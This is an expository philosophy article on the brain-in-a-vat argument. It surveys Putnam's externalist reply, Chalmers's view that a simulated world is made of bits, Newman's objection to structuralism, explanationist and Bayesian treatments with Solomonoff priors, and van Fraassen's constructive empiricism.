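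To be sensorily equivalent to an ordinary life, the simulation has to give the brain the right signals for everything it might try to do. A recording would fit only as long as the brain happened to make the same movements as the person recorded. A limited simulation may also fail. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) mentions the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, in which a computer simulates only California, and anyone who tries to drive to Nevada finds the road closed. People who never tried to leave California would notice nothing.

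### The sceptical argument

The case is a modern version of René Descartes' evil demon, which deceives a person about everything they perceive. Sceptics use it to argue that we know nothing about the world around us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the reasoning in three lines. Applied to a belief about hands, they are:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
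2. I cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The same argument works for trees, cities and nearly everything else.

Premise 1 relies on closure, the principle that if we know something, we can also know what obviously follows from it. Fred Dretske rejected this principle in 1970. He thought that a zoo visitor can know that the animal in a pen is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a mule with painted stripes. Most philosophers who reply to the sceptic accept closure and look for a mistake elsewhere in the argument.

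Premise 2 doesn't follow from sensory equivalence alone, even though a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as we do. A well-painted mule would look just like a zebra, but a zoo visitor still has a good reason to believe that the animal is a zebra, because zoos rarely paint mules. The sceptic can answer that the visitor learned about zoos through the senses, and that a brain in a vat would have learned the same things. So any reason to reject the vat hypothesis has to come from something other than our experiences. It might come from what our words mean, from how well each hypothesis explains our experiences, or from how probable each was to begin with. The sceptic has to show that none of these provides such a reason.

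### What the brain's words refer to

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the hypothesis refutes itself. His argument depends on content externalism, the view that people's surroundings partly determine what they think and mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains this view with Putnam's earlier example of Oscar, who uses the word "water" without knowing any chemistry. On a distant planet, Oscar's double uses the same word for a liquid that looks the same but has a different chemical structure. Each refers to the liquid around him, although the two have the same experiences.

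Putnam then imagines a brain that has always been in a vat, tended by machinery that arose by chance. The brain has never had contact with trees, brains or vats, or with anything it could use to describe them. Putnam concludes that its word "vat" can't refer to real vats. The word might instead refer to vats in the simulated images, or to the parts of the program that produce experiences of vats. The brain is in neither of these, so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false. The thought is also false for anyone who isn't in a vat.

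Other philosophers have put this more briefly:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that we can't assume the second line unless we already know that we speak English and not the vat-brain's language. One reply is that we don't need to know which language we speak. Speakers of either language can truly say "My word 'brain' refers to brains", because they use the same word on both sides of "refers to".

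But a sceptic can use this reply against the first line. If the sentence is true for every speaker, I should also accept that if I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" refers to brains. Putnam avoids this by starting from what we have already learned about brains and about how words get their meanings, rather than trying to prove everything from nothing. He aims to show that the vat hypothesis doesn't fit with what we have learned. Putnam adds that sceptics take their talk of brains and computers from the same picture of the world, so they can't describe their hypothesis without it.

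The standard problem is a brain that someone removed from its body last night. Its words still refer to the hands, brains and vats it has known all its life, so it is wrong if it thinks "I have hands" and right if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat". Putnam later argued that our knowledge of medicine rules this out, since no surgeon could do it. Some philosophers think that this recent version threatens our knowledge as much as the lifelong one, but Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that the recent version is inadequate for the sceptic's purposes. It does threaten less, because a brain that lost its body last night is still right about where it was born and whether the sea contains water. But it is wrong about its hands, and that is enough for the original argument.

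A second problem is that Putnam's argument applies only to some words. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, points out that "water" and "tree" may refer to different things in different surroundings, but "three", "cause" and "computer" probably don't. If so, a brain that has always been in a vat can correctly think "I am in a computer simulation". So even if Putnam has shown that we are not brains in vats, we could still be in a simulation.

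The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Putnam's argument only replaces one worry with another. If a vat-brain can't think the truth about its situation, perhaps we can't think the truth about ours. Some externalists answer that this worry has no content. To make sense of it, we would need to imagine speakers whose words refer to things we can't describe in terms of anything in space and time, and our words give us no way to do that. Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright replied in 2022 that we can still state the worry in very general terms, by saying that there may be facts that would matter enormously to us but involve things we can never refer to.

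### A world made of bits

Chalmers instead argues that if we have always been in a simulation, we still have hands, which are made of bits. His answer doesn't require us to know that we are outside one.

In 2003, Chalmers divided the hypothesis that we have always been in a simulation into three claims: that physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds are also outside the physical world but interact with it. Versions of each claim are familiar from physics, religion or Descartes, and none of them implies that there are no tables or hands. Someone who learned that particles consist of bits could still believe in particles, just as we still believe in chairs after learning that they consist of atoms. He argues that the three claims, plus the detail that the creators designed the computations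 as a simulation, describe the same situation as the vat hypothesis.

Chalmers argues that a brain in a vat can be right to think it is walking in the sun, even though the brain is in a dark room, because a person need not be where their mind is. Even if Descartes was right that our minds are not in space at all, we can still be out in the sun. The vat-brain's word "sun" also refers to something in its simulated world, and its simulated body may really be standing in that sun's light.

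This doesn't make every simulated object real in the ordinary sense. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, and if we aren't in a simulation, no computer model of it has that mass. But if we have always been in one, our word "mass" has always referred to a property of data, and the building has a mass of 331 million kilograms in that sense.

The problem with the sceptical argument then depends on whether it includes the word "handless". If it does, premise 1 is trivially true, but the usual support for premise 2 is that we can't rule out being a brain that receives its experiences from a computer. Chalmers agrees that we can't, but denies that such a brain would be handless in the sense that matters. If we leave the word out, premise 1 fails instead, because I could know that I have hands without knowing whether I am in a vat.

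How long a person has been in a simulation affects which of their beliefs are true. A person who entered one yesterday and seems to be in a Las Vegas casino has false beliefs about the present and true ones about the past. The reverse is true of a person created yesterday, complete with memories, inside a new simulation. Chalmers thinks many of the person's beliefs are true in both cases.

### Newman's objection

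Chalmers later based this reply on structuralism, the view that our claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure. "Mass", for example, means whatever property plays a certain role, which includes making things hard to accelerate and causing experiences of heaviness. If data in a simulation play this role, claims about mass are true there.

Defenders of this view must answer an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to an earlier version. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that knowing only its structure would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

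Newman says two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that whenever members of one are related, their partners in the other are related too. Suppose A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other pairs know each other. If we draw the four people as dots and join those who know each other, we get a ring with the same structure as the group.

Now suppose someone says only that some relation arranges four people in a ring. This is true of any four people, even strangers, because we can list them in any order and define a relation that holds between each person and the next, and between the last and the first. It is equally true of four pebbles. We therefore learn from the statement only how many things there are. In the same way, any collection with enough members has some set of relations with the structure that physics describes.

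If Chalmers's structuralism were of this kind, it would make our beliefs true too easily. "I have hands" would be true in a simulation, but also in a world that contained only my experiences and enough pebbles.

Newman considered allowing only "real" relations, as opposed to those we can define only by listing pairs, but this excludes very little. For example, if we name one object *a* and three others α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" links *a* to each of the others without listing pairs. Allowing only "important" relations doesn't help either, because we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it links. Newman concluded that we must understand at least one relation between unperceived events directly, such as being next to each other in the causal order.

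Chalmers answers the objection in a similar way. His structural claims require reasonably natural properties, connected by laws and causes to each other and to our experiences. The pebbles don't meet this requirement, because putting two of them on a list doesn't make one affect the other. The vat's computer does, because when a simulated ball breaks a simulated window, the data for the ball really change the data for the window, and those data cause the brain's experience of breaking glass. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* also finds that relying on real relations we can experience avoids the objection, but only if we give up pure structuralism.

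This answers Newman, but it raises a problem he foresaw. If we understand causation directly, we may also understand other relations directly, such as spatial distance. The data for two simulated chairs three metres apart may be stored side by side on one chip. If "three metres apart" means more than "related in whatever way plays the role of distance", a vat-brain's beliefs about where things are could all be false.

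In *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019), Jonathan Vogel objects that distance in space obeys necessary truths that another relation need not obey, even if that relation has the same causes and effects. For example, the direct distance between two places can never be longer than a route through a third. Numbers in a computer follow this rule only if the program makes them do so.

Chalmers replies that ordinary talk about space doesn't require anything so special. According to relativity, lengths depend on how the observer is moving, and some versions of quantum mechanics and string theory suggest that space isn't fundamental at all. Even if those theories are true, some people are still six feet tall. He gives similar answers to other ways a simulation differs from an ordinary world: its mass isn't fundamental, a processor comes between every cause and its effect, and someone could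 switch everything off. If we discovered that mass depends on something deeper, or that a god sustains every causal connection, we would not conclude that nothing has mass or that nothing causes anything. These replies are convincing if our words for space and mass are as flexible as Chalmers thinks. Someone who takes "three metres apart" to describe space itself can still say that the vat-brain is wrong.

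Helton (2023) argues that structuralism also doesn't show that we know other minds exist, even if having a mind depends only on how a system functions. It therefore preserves much less of our knowledge than we might hope. A simulated friend could behave just like a real one without having any experiences. Chalmers agrees that this is a separate problem, and points out that we face it outside simulations too.

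### The better explanation

Chalmers admits that his reply fails in one kind of case, where random signals produce all the experiences of an orderly life by an enormous coincidence. No structure would then lie behind the experiences, so the person's beliefs about hands and trees would be false. He rules this case out because it doesn't explain why our experiences are so regular.

Explanationists accept that our beliefs would be false if the vat hypothesis were true. But they argue that we have a reason to believe in the ordinary world because it explains our experiences better than any version of the vat hypothesis does. As Laudan and Leplin said of scientific theories, two hypotheses can predict the same observations without having equal support.

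Vogel has defended this view since 1990. Suppose the vat's computer is as orderly as the ordinary world, with a file for each object that records its position. In the ordinary world, the nature of solid objects in space explains why two of them never occupy the same place. But nothing about files prevents two of them from containing the same position, so the vat hypothesis needs an extra rule to explain why we never experience two objects in one place. Laurence BonJour has argued that solid objects would produce our experiences by their own nature, whereas a demon or computer could do so only by imitating what solid objects would produce. In *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (2018), Hasan develops their approach, arguing that a world of objects in space best explains why our visual experiences present things as arranged in space.

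Chalmers doubts that the simulation is a much worse explanation than the ordinary world. A programmer could store the world as a grid with room for only one object in each cell, so two objects could never be in the same place. Vogel could reply that the programmer's choice of a grid then needs explaining. But the ordinary world also has laws and a starting state that nobody has fully explained, so we would need some way to compare how much each leaves unexplained.

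Even if the ordinary world is the better explanation, it may not be the more probable one. Hasan assumes that better explanations are more probable. We can't test this assumption on the vat hypothesis by checking how often orderly experiences come from ordinary worlds, because every check would give the same result in a vat as in an ordinary world.

### Odds that never change

Bayes' rule shows what our experiences can and can't do. Let O be the ordinary world, V the vat, and e everything someone has sensed and done so far. Then

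P(O | e) / P(V | e) = [P(e | O) / P(e | V)] × [P(O) / P(V)].

The last factor is the odds before any evidence, and the factor before it is the ratio of the evidence's probabilities in the two worlds. If the worlds have the same interface, each history of readings and actions has the same probability in both. The ratio is then 1, so the odds never change, however long the person lives and whatever they try.

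Suppose an imperfect simulation had a 1 per cent chance of showing an obvious glitch each day, and the ordinary world never showed one. After a year without a glitch, the odds in favour of the ordinary world would be about 39 times as high as before. With a perfect simulation, by contrast, someone who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world would still be at 1,000 to 1 after a lifetime. Sameness of evidence therefore doesn't establish premise 2, because if we have good reason to start with high odds, the evidence never gives us a reason to lower them.

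In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set the starting odds. We first choose a programming language that can express any computation. Its programs are written in zeros and ones, and no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program is a hypothesis about where our readings come from. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. As readings arrive, we discard the programs whose output doesn't match. To predict the next reading, we add up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possibility. For an agent that acts, the programs also take its actions as input.

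Suppose the shortest program for the ordinary world is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest for the vat is 1,050 because it also has to describe the vat and its computer. The ordinary world then gets 2⁵⁰ times as much weight, which is odds of about a million billion to one in its favor. Both programs print the same readings, so the readings will never rule out one without also ruling out the other.

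These numbers depend on the language. In another language, a short instruction might stand for a vat and its computer, while the ordinary world might take longer to describe.

| | Ordinary world | Vat | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits | 2⁵⁰ to 1 for the ordinary world |
| Second language | 1,040 bits | 1,030 bits | 2¹⁰ to 1 for the vat |

The choice of language can change the length of the shortest program only by a limited amount. A translator placed in front of a program lets it run in another language, so the shortest program in the new language is never longer than the shortest in the old one plus the translator. When hypotheses make different predictions, evidence can usually overcome this difference. If each reading doubled the odds in favour of the ordinary world, a user of the second language would need only 60 readings to reach the first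 user's starting odds. But readings don't change the odds between equivalent worlds, so the two users will disagree forever about those odds. They will still make the same predictions from these two programs, because both programs print the same thing.

We could insist on a "natural" language, but we would then need a reason to think our idea of a natural language suits the world we live in, because a brain in a vat would have the same idea.

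Even with the programming language settled, a preference for short programs doesn't automatically favour the world we think we live in. A program that calculates the motions of particles and prints what one person senses could describe real particles or a simulation of them. To describe a brain in a vat, it must also include the world outside the vat. But that outer world might follow laws as simple as ours, and vats might arise in it without extra instructions. The program would then need extra bits only to pick out whose sensations to print. If that universe contained 1,000 brains in vats for every ordinary person with the same experiences, and picking out each one took the same number of bits, the vats together would get 1,000 times as much weight. Nick Bostrom has suggested that simulated beings may outnumber others.

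### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

We could also refuse to choose between equivalent hypotheses. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar position about science, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, whether or not anyone ever observes them. Van Fraassen holds that we can accept, use and develop a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate.

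One of his examples comes from Isaac Newton, who believed in absolute space. In Newton's theory, the whole solar system could be at rest in absolute space or moving through it at any constant velocity, and all the motions we can observe would be the same. A scientist can use the theory without believing that the solar system has any particular absolute velocity.

Believing only that a theory is empirically adequate is also safer than believing it is true. Every true theory is adequate, but a false theory may be adequate too, so adequacy is always at least as probable as truth. Critics reply that believing a theory is adequate already goes far beyond the evidence, because adequacy covers everything observable in the past and future. They ask why, if we can trust a theory about eclipses a thousand years from now, we can't trust it about electrons. Van Fraassen answers that a belief about future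 eclipses could turn out to be wrong when someone looks, while believing in electrons as well adds risk without exposing the theory to any further test.

Constructive empiricism isn't a reply to the vat sceptic, and van Fraassen didn't intend it as one. He counts hands, trees and the moons of Jupiter as observable, so he believes what a good theory implies about them, and those are exactly the beliefs the sceptic doubts. To extend his policy to the vat, we would have to believe only that our experiences will continue as if there were hands and trees.
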